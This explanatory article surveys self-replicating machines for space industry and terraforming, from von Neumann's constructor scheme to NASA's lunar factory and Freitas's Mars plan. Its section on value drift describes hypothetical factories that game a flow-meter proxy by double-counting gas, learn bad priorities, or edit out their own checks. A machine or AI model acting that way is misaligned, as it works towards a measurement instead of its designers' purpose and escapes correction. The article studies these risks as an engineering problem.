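# Self-replicating machines for space colonisation and the stability of their values

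## Self-replicating space machines and what it means for their values to stay the same

A self-replicating system is a machine or factory that can build a working copy of itself from the materials and energy around it. Such systems are appealing for space work mostly because they would save on launch costs. One rocket delivers one factory, that factory builds more, and together they do work that would require more machinery than anyone could afford to launch from Earth. Proposed uses range from lunar mining to terraforming, which means changing a planet's environment so that people can live there with little or no life support.

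Terraforming would take centuries and many generations of machines, and for much of that time the machines would be too distant or too numerous for people to correct a fault promptly. The design therefore has to ensure that the ten-thousandth factory still works towards the purpose people gave the first, but it is not obvious what in a machine must stay the same for that to happen.

In engineering, the seed is the first unit of a self-replicating system, which people build and deliver. In NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), it is a 100-ton factory on the Moon. Closure is the share of its own matter, parts, energy and information that a system can supply without imports. The NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for that fuse. Its closure is almost zero because everything else was done for it. Ellery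 and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (2019), describe a lunar machine with much higher closure, which would get its metals, glass and ceramics from the Moon but would still need salt from Earth. A generation is one round of copying, and Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), define replication time as the time one generation takes.

The theory of self-replicating machines came before the engineering. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, set out the logic of machine reproduction in lectures in 1948 and 1949. In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", seashore machines that would use air, water, soil and sunlight to multiply for human use. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of the field, recounts the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 thought experiments, in which replicating machines transform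 deserts on Earth and terraform other planets. In 1980 Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, imagined the machines aboard starships and took the absence of such probes as evidence that no other intelligent species exists. That summer a NASA study team developed a concept for a self-replicating lunar factory, which the agency did not pursue.

### Von Neumann's scheme

People often argue that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

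In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann escaped the regress by using one description in two ways. He imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures these parts (switches, girders, artificial muscles, cutters, welders, sensors) drifting on a lake. The description is a long chain of girders, in which a protruding side girder stands for a one and its absence for a zero.

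The machine has three working units. The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine X and builds X from the parts around it, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, takes a description and makes two of it, without acting on anything written there. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off and handles the packing. If φ(X) stands for the description of X, one cycle runs as follows:

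1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which builds X and consumes one copy.
3. C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X with a description of X attached. If X is A+B+C, a machine A+B+C that carries its own description, φ(A+B+C), replicates itself by producing another A+B+C that carries φ(A+B+C). However, the parent has then given away its only description and cannot replicate again. An editorial note in von Neumann's book gives a fix in which B makes three copies, so that parent and offspring each end up with one.

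The description φ(A+B+C) avoids an infinite regress because it covers only the three units and not itself. It can leave itself out because the copier, rather than the constructor, supplies the offspring's description, duplicating the chain girder by girder without interpreting it. Von Neumann also argued that the scheme is not circular, since he had defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A+B+C as the X. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and duplicate it in a separate step.

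This is a result about logic. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, points out that the machine has no energy supply and no way to repair itself, and the design avoids the problem of closure because the parts on the lake are ready-made.

Von Neumann then added a unit D, meaning anything the machine makes or does besides replicating, and asked what happens when the description changes at random. If the change is in the part describing A, B or C, the offspring is sterile and can't pass the fault on. If it is in the part describing D, the offspring has D′ in place of D, replicates normally, and passes D′ on. Replication therefore filters out faults in the machinery of replication but few others. In a space factory, most of what determines the factory's purpose would belong to D, where a fault can pass from one generation to the next without stopping replication.

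Von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve. He counted inheritable mutation as a success and included it in his definition of self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals. Engineers who want one purpose to last for centuries have adopted an architecture that he designed to allow change.

### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose that every machine makes r offspring in each generation and then carries on working. Each machine becomes 1+r machines, so after m generations a single seed has become

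(1+r)^m

machines. With two offspring each, the count goes 1, 3, 9, 27. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, uses the formula to show that thirteen generations at this rate give about 1.5 million machines (3^13 is 1,594,323), while machines with one offspring per generation need 20 or 21 generations to get there.

Published totals can overcount the machines. Ellery gives 424 billion for 24 generations at two offspring each, but a population that triples each generation reaches 3^24, or about 282 billion. The larger number adds the populations of all 24 generations, so it counts surviving parents again in each generation. Ellery and Eiben write their formula as a sum of this kind.

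The formula also assumes that no machine fails, that materials never run short and that every machine keeps replicating. Under other schemes, the population grows far more slowly. Freitas and Merkle describe studies from 1980 in which each machine makes a fixed number of replicas and later turns to production. If each machine makes two, the total thirteen generations after the first machine is 1+2+4+…+8,192, or 16,383 machines, about a hundredth of what the simple formula gives.

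For the stability of values, the number of successive copyings between a machine and the seed matters as well as the size of the population. If every machine makes two copies in each generation, there are nine machines after two generations: the seed, four direct copies of it and four copies of those copies. After thirteen generations there are 1.6 million machines, but only 8,192 of them are thirteen copyings from the seed, and the average is between eight and nine. A very large population can therefore arise with few successive copyings of any one program.

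### Objective, program and values

A factory on Mars might make oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the air, store it for settlers, and build more factories like itself. Its objective is the task its designers specify, such as keeping the settlement supplied with breathable oxygen. Its program, the counterpart of von Neumann's φ, is the set of stored instructions it follows and copies into its offspring. Its values are the parts of its program and learned state that determine which outcomes it works towards. Calling these "values" does not imply that the factory feels or wants anything.

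A factory's values can differ from its designers' objective from the first day. Suppose the designers want to supply settlers with oxygen, and they program the factory to choose whichever schedule gives the highest reading on a flow meter at the storage tank. As long as the plumbing is sound, a high reading means plenty of oxygen. But if a faulty valve sends the same gas past the meter twice, the reading goes up without giving the settlers any more oxygen, and nothing in the program favours mending the valve. A thousand perfect copies of the factory would all have the same flaw, so stable values are worth having only if they were right to begin with.

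Value drift is a change in the values of a machine, or of a line of copies, that nobody authorised. Engineers can measure copying fidelity, the probability that an offspring's program is identical to its parent's, but an identical program doesn't guarantee the same values, because two factories with the same program can learn different things. The program can also change while the values stay the same. NASA expected people to redesign later lunar factories by remote control to improve or enlarge successive systems, and a factory can get a better drill without changing its purpose. Changed output is also a poor sign of value drift, since a factory that makes less oxygen during a dust storm may still have exactly the same goal.

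### Four ways the values could change

Values can change through copying errors, which von Neumann's D′ illustrates. Suppose the Martian program divides each factory's effort between making oxygen and building new factories, and a copying error in one offspring cuts the oxygen share. The altered factory then builds two offspring per generation, while its siblings build one each. After ten generations, its line has 3^10, or 59,049, factories, and a sibling's line has 1,024. This is selection, the spread of variants that replicate faster or survive longer than others, and it requires no intention. NASA noted a starker version, in which machines that can duplicate themselves and their instructions tend to drive out machines that cannot.

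Self-replicating software has evolved functions that nobody planned. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs compete for memory and processor time to copy themselves, with some random errors in the copying. *More Recent Developments* describes how faster replicators evolved there, along with parasites that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code to do so. Ray introduced the errors deliberately, whereas the designers of a self-replicating factory would try to prevent them. How worrying the risk is for such a factory depends on how often errors get past its designers' checks, and on how many of those errors leave a machine that still works.

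Online learning, which changes a machine's behaviour after deployment, can change its values without any copying error. The oxygen factory might adjust its schedule by trial and find that running gas past the meter twice counts as much as making more. Or a run of bad winters might teach it to put stored power ahead of oxygen, and it might continue to do so after the winters improve. In both cases the stored program would remain unchanged, bit for bit. Ellery and Eiben therefore treat learning and evolution as separate dangers with separate remedies. They propose error-correcting codes (redundant data that let a machine find and repair copying errors) against evolution, and neural networks with fixed weights, trained before deployment, against learning. They admit that fixing the weights poses a quandary, because no two manufactured analogue circuits are quite alike and each needs some tuning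 after it is built.

A factory's method of replication determines whether its offspring inherit what it has learned. In von Neumann's scheme they do not, because they are built from a stored description that the parent's experience does not change. Richard Laing, who later led the NASA team, showed in the 1970s that a simple automaton could reproduce by inspecting its own body, and could then pass on characteristics acquired during its lifetime. A Martian factory that copied its current state into its offspring, perhaps to save them years of learning, would also pass on what it had learned, including any bad habits.

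Deliberate self-revision goes further, because the machine rewrites its own program. The factory might shorten its program so that its offspring can start production sooner, and in doing so drop the routine that compares the tank's contents with what the settlers use. By the factory's current values the edit is an improvement, and every descendant inherits it. In 1991, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin discussed artificial life that modifies its own genetic material. Self-revision may be hard to do without. According to *More Recent Developments*, the NASA team thought that any machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need "a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming". An engineer could allow the factory to rewrite its drilling routines and forbid it to change anything that bears on its purpose, but the shortened program suggests that the boundary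 would be hard to draw.

Commands from outside can change the values of a factory even if it copies perfectly, learns nothing and never edits itself. Designers want to be able to send such commands, and Tipler thought a probe could hardly become obsolete because its makers could radio it the plans for new devices. If the settlement's government tells the Martian factories to switch from oxygen to water, the change in their values is authorised and doesn't count as drift. The same message forged by a rival would cause value drift, even though the physical events inside the factories may be identical. NASA compared this weakness to viral infection, in which a cell reads a virus's genes with the same machinery it uses for its own and fills with virus particles until it bursts. A constructor that builds from any description it receives can be abused in the same way unless something checks where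 the description came from. Sealing the factories against all messages would keep out the forger, but it would also stop the settlers from correcting a copying error, a bad lesson or a careless edit.

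## Engineering studies and hardware: how far self-replication has been worked out

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials. Engineers have a handful of designs, some far more detailed than others, and some hardware that carries out parts of the process. The gaps in the designs matter for the stability of values as well as for feasibility, because a factory's computers, which hold its program, would be among the hardest things for it to make.

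The economic case for self-replicating machinery goes back to a 1979 NASA working group that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon for power satellites. Freitas and Merkle report the group's estimate that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to do this, while 100 tons of self-replicating machinery would take less than 20. The organisers of the 1980 summer study still planned to avoid full self-replication because they thought it too controversial. The head of NASA, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone study it, and four participants split off to form their own team.

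### The 100-ton lunar seed

In NASA's plan, the seed arrives on the Moon packed up. Robots first put up a small temporary solar array, choose the exact site and plant three radio beacons so that the other machines can find their position. Mining robots level the ground. Five paving robots then use focused sunlight to melt the soil into flat basalt slabs, which they spend a year laying as a platform. Other robots move the main computer to the centre, raise a roof of solar cells three or four metres above the ground, and install the production machinery under it. The result is a disc 120 metres across.

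From then on, the factory turns soil into machines. The mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry the soil to hoppers. A chemical sector sorts the grains into minerals with an electric field and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. The mining robots tip the waste back into the inner side of the pit so the platform can later expand over it. A fabrication sector casts parts from basalt, iron and aluminium and uses lasers to finish those that need the most precision. An assembly sector stores the parts, fits them together, inspects them and passes them to mobile robots, which add them to the rim of the factory or use them for repairs. The factory can grow outwards this way, and can also build new seeds and send them elsewhere.

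The team estimated the mass of each subsystem, for a total of 63 to 146 tons. Much of the spread comes from the chemical sector, at 15 to 76 tons, and the fabrication sector, at 137 kilograms to 20 tons. Describing the seed takes 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), more than a third of which is a map of the landing site.

The team chose both the 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time in advance. It settled on 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, partly as a compromise between earlier estimates, and partly because NASA's administrator and others had already used the figure in public. It then estimated that machinery able to produce 100 tons of itself in a year might weigh about 100 tons. The rough numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but they don't show that a real factory would replicate in a year.

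The year is also a working year, which the team's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because of the long lunar night. The study's best-known forecast is that output could reach a million tons a year within ten years, which is twenty calendar years in the table. The forecast also requires every factory to help build every new one, with no loss from coordination. If each factory works only on its own replica, output after the same twenty years is 51,200 tons a year.

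### Finding what the factory cannot make

If the lunar factory needs a lens for its finishing laser, the designers add a lens-grinding machine. That machine has bearings, so they add a machine to make bearings, which has parts of its own. Each part the factory can't make is a failure of closure, and NASA's team devised a procedure for finding and filling these gaps.

The designers ask whether the system can assemble all its own machines, then whether it can make all their subassemblies, the parts of those, the materials in the parts, and so on down to the minerals in the soil. They ask the same about transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and power. In each case, they ask whether the system can do the task at all, do enough of it, and do it fast enough. Wherever the answer is no, they add or redesign a machine, or accept a longer replication time, and go through the questions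 again, including any new machine. Once every answer is yes, they repeat the exercise to remove spare capacity.

Whether this process ever ends depends on an average. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, m new parts that were not in the design before. A design that begins with P parts then grows to

P(1 + m + m² + m³ + …)

parts. If m is less than one, the total is P/(1 − m), which is twice the original number of parts when m is 0.5 and ten times when m is 0.9. If m is one or more, the list never stops growing. The team argued that closure must be possible in principle, because the world's machines already make all the world's machines. But that economy has people in it, and the team conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

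The team found the procedure cumbersome and calculated closure figures only for chemical elements. Georg von Tiesenhausen, one of its members, later applied to NASA to study closure further, but according to Freitas and Merkle, nothing seems to have come of it.

For the elements, the team calculated how much soil the factory must dig to supply itself. If an element makes up a share O of the factory and a share I of the soil, and the chemical sector recovers a share E of what is there, then each kilogram of factory requires

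R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil. The team took E to be 0.93. Soil in the lunar maria, the dark plains, contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so a factory that was 1% copper would have to process nearly 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of itself. A factory that was 10% aluminium would need only 1.6 kilograms of soil to supply it, since aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil. This is a good reason to wire the factory with aluminium, as the team proposed. Because the same soil can yield every element in turn, the scarcest one sets the figure for the whole factory.

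A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms, so a new 100-ton factory would consume 4,500 tons of soil. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the factory's mass, and nearly all the remaining soil was needed for the last few percent. The team concluded that importing 5–10% of the mass from Earth might be cheaper than importing nothing.

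These percentages are weak evidence that the factory can make its own parts, because it could have all the silicon it needs and still be far from able to make a computer chip. The team left electronics out of its description of the fabrication sector, and one of the study's participants covered them in a separate paper. The mass table lists three tons for electronics in brackets, but the sector's lower total, 137 kilograms, clearly excludes them.

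### Starting with less than a replicator

Later designers have tried to launch much less. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, start with 7.7 tons on the Moon. They use lighter machines than NASA did. Their five excavators together weigh less than half a ton, compared with 4.4 tons for NASA's mining robots. They also drop the requirement that the first machines be able to copy themselves.

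The first set of machines proposed by Metzger and colleagues consists of a power station, excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. It takes in 20 kilograms of soil an hour and turns out 4 kilograms of parts. The second generation is worse because only poor alloys are available, and its machines have to be two and a half times as heavy. Later generations improve and need fewer imports. The third makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon, and the sixth makes all of them. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting lunar industry with the machines of the 1700s and helping it catch up within a few decades. People on Earth operate the robots at first, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, and control becomes automatic in stages.

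With generations two years apart, their spreadsheet model produces an independent lunar industry in roughly two decades. The slow version requires launching 12 tons in total and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. The fast version requires launching 41 tons and ends with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. These results depend heavily on printer speed, which the model sets at half a kilogram an hour. The commercial printers they used as a reference managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at those speeds a generation could take as long as ten years. They propose printing moulds and casting most of the parts from metal, which they expect to be much faster.

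In the slow version, the industry stays at around 100 tons until it becomes independent, and Metzger and colleagues see this as agreeing with NASA's figure for the seed. The match is weak evidence, because NASA's figure was partly a convention and the industry levels off at that mass only when the modellers halve the production rate.

Metzger and colleagues decline to call their machines self-replicators, since each generation makes something more advanced than itself. To keep values stable, designers could not simply require every offspring's program to match its parent's, because new kinds of machinery need new instructions. They would need a way to tell intended changes from unintended ones. This would be fairly easy in the early generations, when people would be operating the robots and supplying the computers, and could inspect or replace the programs. But imports can't continue for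 ever if the industry keeps growing. Metzger and colleagues find that within a few decades the Moon would need more computer chips than anyone could afford to launch, even though chips are tiny.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a probe that always needs some components from Earth, so that engineers could build it soon. The probe weighs under 100 kilograms, not counting the spare components it carries for its copies. It scoops metal powder from one kind of asteroid and material for a binder from another, mixes them into a metal clay and prints its own mechanical parts. A robotic arm assembles these parts with computers, sensors, solar cells and wiring from Earth, and replication stops when the imported components run out.

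Borgue and Hein put the replicated share at roughly 70% of the probe's mass, or 47 kilograms out of 70. Most of those 47 kilograms are mining and printing equipment, which an ordinary probe doesn't need. An ordinary probe with the same instruments would weigh 25 kilograms, and each replica still needs 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, so replication saves about two kilograms per probe. They accordingly find that the design begins to save on launch costs only after about 17 replications, or after seven if the replicated share rose to 75%.

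A probe bound for another star could not count on any supplies, and *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) puts the closure it would need at 100%. Robert Freitas, who later edited the NASA study, designed such a probe in 1980. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes its payload as a 450-tonne factory (433 tons in NASA's study) that grows to full size after landing, with thirteen kinds of equipment, from mining excavators to robots that only check other robots' work. Ellery thinks modern methods could merge many of these. For example, a 3D printer does some of the work of both fabrication and assembly, and making parts only when a machine needs them would eliminate the warehouse. But in NASA's lunar factory, the warehouse kept assembly going when something upstream broke down, and a factory light-years from help may need that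 buffer more than one on the Moon.

| Design | Starting mass | Time per generation | Supplies from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | None in principle; 5–10% of mass if cheaper |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 7.7 tons, with 12 to 41 tons launched in all | 2 years | Electronics, falling to none by the sixth generation |
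| Borgue and Hein's asteroid probe | Under 100 kg, plus spare components | None given | Electronics, solar cells and optics, about 30% of each copy |

Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine, which uses imported salt, comes closest of the recent designs to full closure. That claim depends on how much of the machinery people can make from lunar materials in practice, and some relevant hardware exists.

### What people have built

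NASA's team proposed demonstrating self-replication in four stages, which are still useful for measuring progress. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, copies its program into the replica and switches it on. In Phase B, it also makes other useful products. In Phase C, it gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts itself, including parts for the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it gets only soil and ore.

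Phase A includes what the team called a fertility test, in which the replica must build a replica of its own. Passing would show that the replica had inherited the ability to replicate, but not that the rest of the program had been copied correctly, since a fault in von Neumann's unit D leaves replication intact. Engineers would need a separate test to check that a robot's purpose had survived copying.

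The robots built so far belong at the Phase A end of the scale. Borgue and Hein review the field from the self-reproducing mechanisms that Lionel Penrose described in 1959 to the modular robots of the 2000s. Some are sets of passive pieces that join when shaken, while others are robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules. In each case people supplied the finished parts, much as von Neumann's imaginary lake did. Ellery mentions a similar 2002 experiment that demonstrated some of the assembly steps for a self-replicating lunar rover.

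Other groups have started instead with making parts and materials. Ellery reports that his group at Carleton University in Canada has 3D-printed electric motors. These matter because nearly everything that moves in a factory needs a motor, and Borgue and Hein's probe would have to bring the electrical parts of its motors from Earth. Ellery says the materials for his motors could come from asteroids or moons. That claim concerns what those places contain, and doesn't show that the materials can be dug up, refined and printed into a motor. His work on electronics is less advanced. He says his group has identified a way to print the circuits of a neural network from a similar range of materials, but he does not claim to have made a working computer that way.

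For mining and refining, Metzger and colleagues describe robotic excavators and small chemical plants that NASA and its partners tested in the field, including on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. The plants produced oxygen, but the more complex processes that a lunar industry needs had not yet been tested this way. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft have collected material from asteroids. A printer on the International Space Station has made plastic parts since 2016. On Earth, the company Planetary Resources printed an object from powdered meteorite, which shows that a printer can use asteroid metal that has already been found, delivered and ground up.

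Companies have proposed ways to mine asteroids, but none of those Borgue and Hein surveyed in 2020 had fully developed and tested equipment that could harvest resources in space. The Asteroid Mining Corporation proposed a mining probe for 2028 that would use 3D printing, and TransAstra proposed to enclose asteroids in bags and excavate them with concentrated sunlight.

Borgue and Hein concluded that full self-replication is beyond current manufacturing and AI, though they thought a partly self-replicating probe could fly within ten years. Ellery calls self-replication "under development and imminent". Both assess much the same hardware, but Ellery gives more weight to the possibility that motors and circuits, two of the hardest items on the import list, may be printable. But no one has yet joined the pieces into a production chain from soil to a working machine, and the closure problem is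 largely about whether such a chain can work.

### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, argues in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) that discussions of the subject cover mining local material and building a copy in a single sentence, though these steps contain most of the difficulty. He accepts that physics allows self-replication but doubts whether a small set of machines can rebuild the whole sequence of industrial processes before they wear out.

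Marinko begins with ore. Digging up an asteroid is easy compared with concentrating its useful elements, which on Earth relies on gravity, water and air. Magnetic and electrostatic sorting might work instead, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale, and asteroid dust is fine, sticky and electrically charged. The problem is serious for Borgue and Hein's probe, whose printer needs clean metal powder, but less so for machines on the Moon or Mars, which have some gravity. Commenters on Marinko's article suggested spinning the equipment to imitate gravity, or starting with asteroids that are already mostly iron and nickel.

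A furnace needs a lining that survives the heat, and making the lining takes a furnace. A seed can bring its first lining from Earth, but linings wear out and every new factory needs its own. NASA's design includes a kiln for heat-resistant ceramics, with alumina from the soil as a raw material. Marinko would probably not accept this, because NASA drew it as boxes and arrows, and he asks for a process flowsheet with the quantities of everything that goes in and comes out at each step. He knows of no study that has worked through the lining problem in that detail. Ellery and Eiben's plan to make ceramics on the Moon answers the objection in principle, since it names a local source, but whether the kiln could make enough linings for itself and its successors depends on the quantities. One commenter's recollection that a chemist who had worked on metallurgy for space thought the problem would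 take a decade or two to solve is encouraging, but it is very weak evidence.

Marinko also doubts that machines would last. The two Voyager spacecraft have operated for nearly 50 years, which is about the longest experience we have. An interstellar probe might travel for tens of thousands of years while radiation damages its materials, its joints slowly diffuse and its repair equipment ages. Voyages within the solar system are short, and a factory there can replace old machines with new ones. Metzger and colleagues retire most of their equipment after each two-year generation. But replacement requires more copying, so a project that lasts for centuries would reduce wear in the hardware while creating more opportunities for error in the program.

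His strongest objection is to the 90–96% closure that he says NASA assumed. The attribution is not quite right, because the study took that range from earlier work on space factories that did not replicate, but his objection doesn't depend on the figure's source or exact value. The missing few percent are the hardest things to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Most of these are light, so a percentage by mass hides the difficulty. Borgue and Hein's numbers support his objection.

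Insulation is the weakest of his examples. He points out that nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from petrochemicals, which an asteroid or a moon lacks, and that glass or ceramic substitutes are heavy and brittle. NASA's team had proposed one of those substitutes, aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt. It may also be possible to make plastic without oil. Metzger and colleagues would use carbon compounds in the ice at the lunar poles, and several commenters noted that some asteroids are rich in carbon, which ordinary chemistry could turn into the same molecules. Each of these options requires more machines, and therefore more parts that the factory must be able to make, but none of them looks unworkable.

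The semiconductor challenge is much harder to answer. A modern chip factory needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and Marinko suspects that shrinking one to fit inside a seed "may be the entire problem". Metzger and colleagues would put a chip-making plant on the Moon by their fifth generation and accept cruder chips than Earth's, but they rely on future robots to build it. Ellery's printed neural circuits would avoid the need for a chip factory, and a machine that could run on them would need far fewer kinds of material and equipment. So far the process is only a proposal. Meeting Marinko's challenge would require showing that the circuits work, that a factory can make them from materials it has refined itself, and that they are good enough to control that factory.

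## A worked design: terraforming Mars and Venus with replicating factories

Suppose engineers overcome these problems and build a seed that can make every part it needs, including computer chips. In *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)*, Freitas (1985; dated 1983 by Freitas and Merkle) calculated what such a seed could do to a whole planet. His calculations are simple enough to check, and they give an idea of how many machines would have to keep to one purpose, and for how long.

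Freitas borrows NASA's 100-ton factory and its one-year replication time. Each factory uses one megawatt of power and occupies a disc with a radius of 50 metres, slightly smaller than NASA's platform. He also assumes that a factory with full closure can make anything physically possible, which the NASA team suggested but did not prove. The plan depends on this assumption because the factories spend their first decades building more factories and must then switch to other work.

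### Covering Mars

One disc covers 7,854 square metres, and Mars has a surface of 1.44 × 10^14 square metres, so it would take about 18 billion factories to cover the planet. Freitas proposes to land a single seed and let it replicate until there are enough.

He speeds up the growth by having every factory help to build every new one. The seed takes a year to build the first replica. Two factories then take half a year to build the next, three take a third of a year, and so on. The time needed for N replicas, in years, is

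T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58, which gives about 24 years for 18 billion replicas. If each factory works only on its own replica, the population doubles once a year and takes about 34 years to reach the same size, or 35 by Freitas's formula, which adds a year.

Factories replicate faster when they cooperate because new factories start work sooner. A factory building alone takes a year to finish a replica, which can't do any work until then. If factories pool their work, they finish some replicas early, and those help build the rest. Compound interest works the same way. At an annual rate of 100%, a balance doubles in a year if interest is added once at the end, but grows to about 2.72 times its original size if interest compounds continuously.

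Taken literally, the formula gives absurd results near the end, when each replica would take less than two milliseconds to build and every factory on Mars would contribute about five milligrams to it. But factories could get nearly the same benefit by cooperating in local groups of ten. Each group would finish a replica every tenth of a year, and the factories would fill the planet in about 25 years.

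Transport is a harder problem. At this rate of growth, nearly two-thirds of the factories appear in the final year. If they spread outwards from one landing site, the edge of the covered area has to advance about 6,200 kilometres in that year, over canyons, volcanoes and polar ice. Freitas's formula includes no time for this travel. He acknowledges neglecting crowding and transport later in the paper, when he estimates how fast replicators could dismantle whole planets, but they matter on Mars too.

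Freitas doesn't discuss which factory would supply the program when several build a replica together. In von Neumann's scheme, one parent copies its own description. Ten factories building a replica together could compare their programs before copying one, which might catch some errors.

### Making the oxygen

Once the factories cover Mars, they stop replicating and start releasing oxygen. Freitas aims for an oxygen pressure of 150 millibars, which he considers the minimum for breathing and which is about 70% of the oxygen pressure at sea level on Earth. That requires 6 × 10^17 kilograms of oxygen. Martian soil consists largely of oxides, and he estimates that freeing the oxygen takes at least 10 million joules per kilogram.

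He assumes that each factory can release 100 tons of oxygen a year, the same mass it previously produced as machinery. At that rate, the fleet needs about 330 years, which brings the total to about 350. He thinks the rate could be higher because releasing a gas is simpler than building a factory. At more than 4.4 times the assumed rate, the whole project would take less than a century.

The oxygen could also come from ice. Freitas used an estimate that Mars has 3 × 10^18 kilograms of ice, and the plan would need 23% of it. *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming* (Stork and DeBenedictis, 2025) reports five million cubic kilometres of confirmed ice, about 50% more than that estimate. But splitting water also produces hydrogen, which as a liquid would fill a cube 100 kilometres on a side. Freitas thought it too dangerous to release into the air, where it would remain for about 10,000 years.

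Freeman Dyson had suggested bringing the ice from Enceladus, a moon of Saturn. In a 1970 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, he described a replicating machine on Enceladus that builds a fleet of small solar sailboats, each carrying a block of ice to Mars. Freitas calls this a needless complication. Mars already has enough oxygen, and people can't breathe water, so the project would still need machinery or plants on a planetary scale to process it.

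### Does Mars have enough power?

At one megawatt each, 18 billion factories use 1.8 × 10^16 watts. Freitas describes this as solar power, but Mars does not get enough sunlight. A megawatt spread over 7,854 square metres is 127 watts per square metre. Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, puts sunlight at Mars at 589 watts per square metre, which averages 147 over the whole globe, night side included. The factories would have to convert 86% of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere into usable power. They would use more power than Mars absorbs, which Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026), in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars*, put at about 1.6 × 10^16 watts.

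Turyshev calculates that panels converting 20% of the absorbed sunlight would need about 45,000 square metres to produce a megawatt. That is nearly six times the area of one of Freitas's discs, so Mars has room for about 3.2 billion of Freitas's factories. Having fewer factories hardly affects the growth stage, which still takes between 22 and 23 years. But at 100 tons of oxygen each per year, the factories would need about 1,900 years to make the atmosphere.

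The chemistry itself needs much less power. Freeing 100 tons of oxygen a year takes at least 32 kilowatts, about 3% of a factory's megawatt. Despite the shortage of sunlight, the smaller fleet could therefore still meet Freitas's 330-year timetable, but only if each factory made 570 tons a year. Breaking the chemical bonds would then take at least 180 kilowatts, nearly a fifth of each factory's electricity, and the rest would have to cover mining, transport, repairs and waste heat.

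Nuclear power would avoid the shortage, but it would also heat the planet. Kite and colleagues estimate that an extra 1.3 × 10^16 watts would give large areas of Mars a season above freezing. Freitas's original fleet would release more heat than that, which might help, since his plan does little else to warm Mars. He suggests the machines could warm the poles by moving rock from Tharsis, a huge volcanic region, to steady the planet's tilt, but he doesn't work this out.

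### Nitrogen and rust

Freitas says he is leaving out the shortage of nitrogen, which he calls a severe problem for every terraforming scheme. On Earth, nitrogen dilutes the oxygen and makes fires less fierce. Turyshev's benchmark for Mars is 500 millibars of nitrogen, which would weigh more than three times as much as all of Freitas's oxygen. The top 100 metres of soil would have to be 6.7% nitrogen to supply it. DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues, in *The case for Mars terraforming research*, cite measurements of only 110 to 300 parts per million of nitrate and nitrite.

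People might manage without nitrogen in the air. Stork and DeBenedictis propose the same 150 millibars of almost pure oxygen as Freitas, and note that the crew of Apollo 7 breathed pure oxygen at more than twice that pressure for ten days. They place their atmosphere below the flammability limit, though they expect some materials to burn more easily than on Earth. An ecosystem would still need nitrogen, and something would have to recapture the nitrogen that rotting plants released into the air.

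Keeping the oxygen in the air is another problem. Turyshev calculates that iron-bearing rock to a depth of 100 metres could absorb 9 × 10^17 kilograms of oxygen, 1.5 times what Freitas wants to release, and notes that digging exposes fresh rock to the air. Freitas's factories would dig up the entire surface to an average depth of about four metres. They would also leave behind about 10^18 kilograms of refined metals or enriched ore, which he counts as a benefit to settlers. But if the factories get their oxygen by removing it from those metals, the metals could in principle reabsorb all of it, so someone would have to seal them off or use them in forms that don't rust.

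### Venus

Venus has the opposite problem, an atmosphere that is far too thick and hot. Freitas would blast it away with an asteroid about the size of 624 Hektor, which shares Jupiter's orbit. A seed lands on Hektor and replicates into a factory that builds thrusters. These push the asteroid towards Jupiter, whose gravity swings it towards Venus, and the factory breaks it into self-steering pieces before it hits. His calculation of the mass required assumes that all the impact energy goes into removing gas, though a real impact would also heat and shatter rock.

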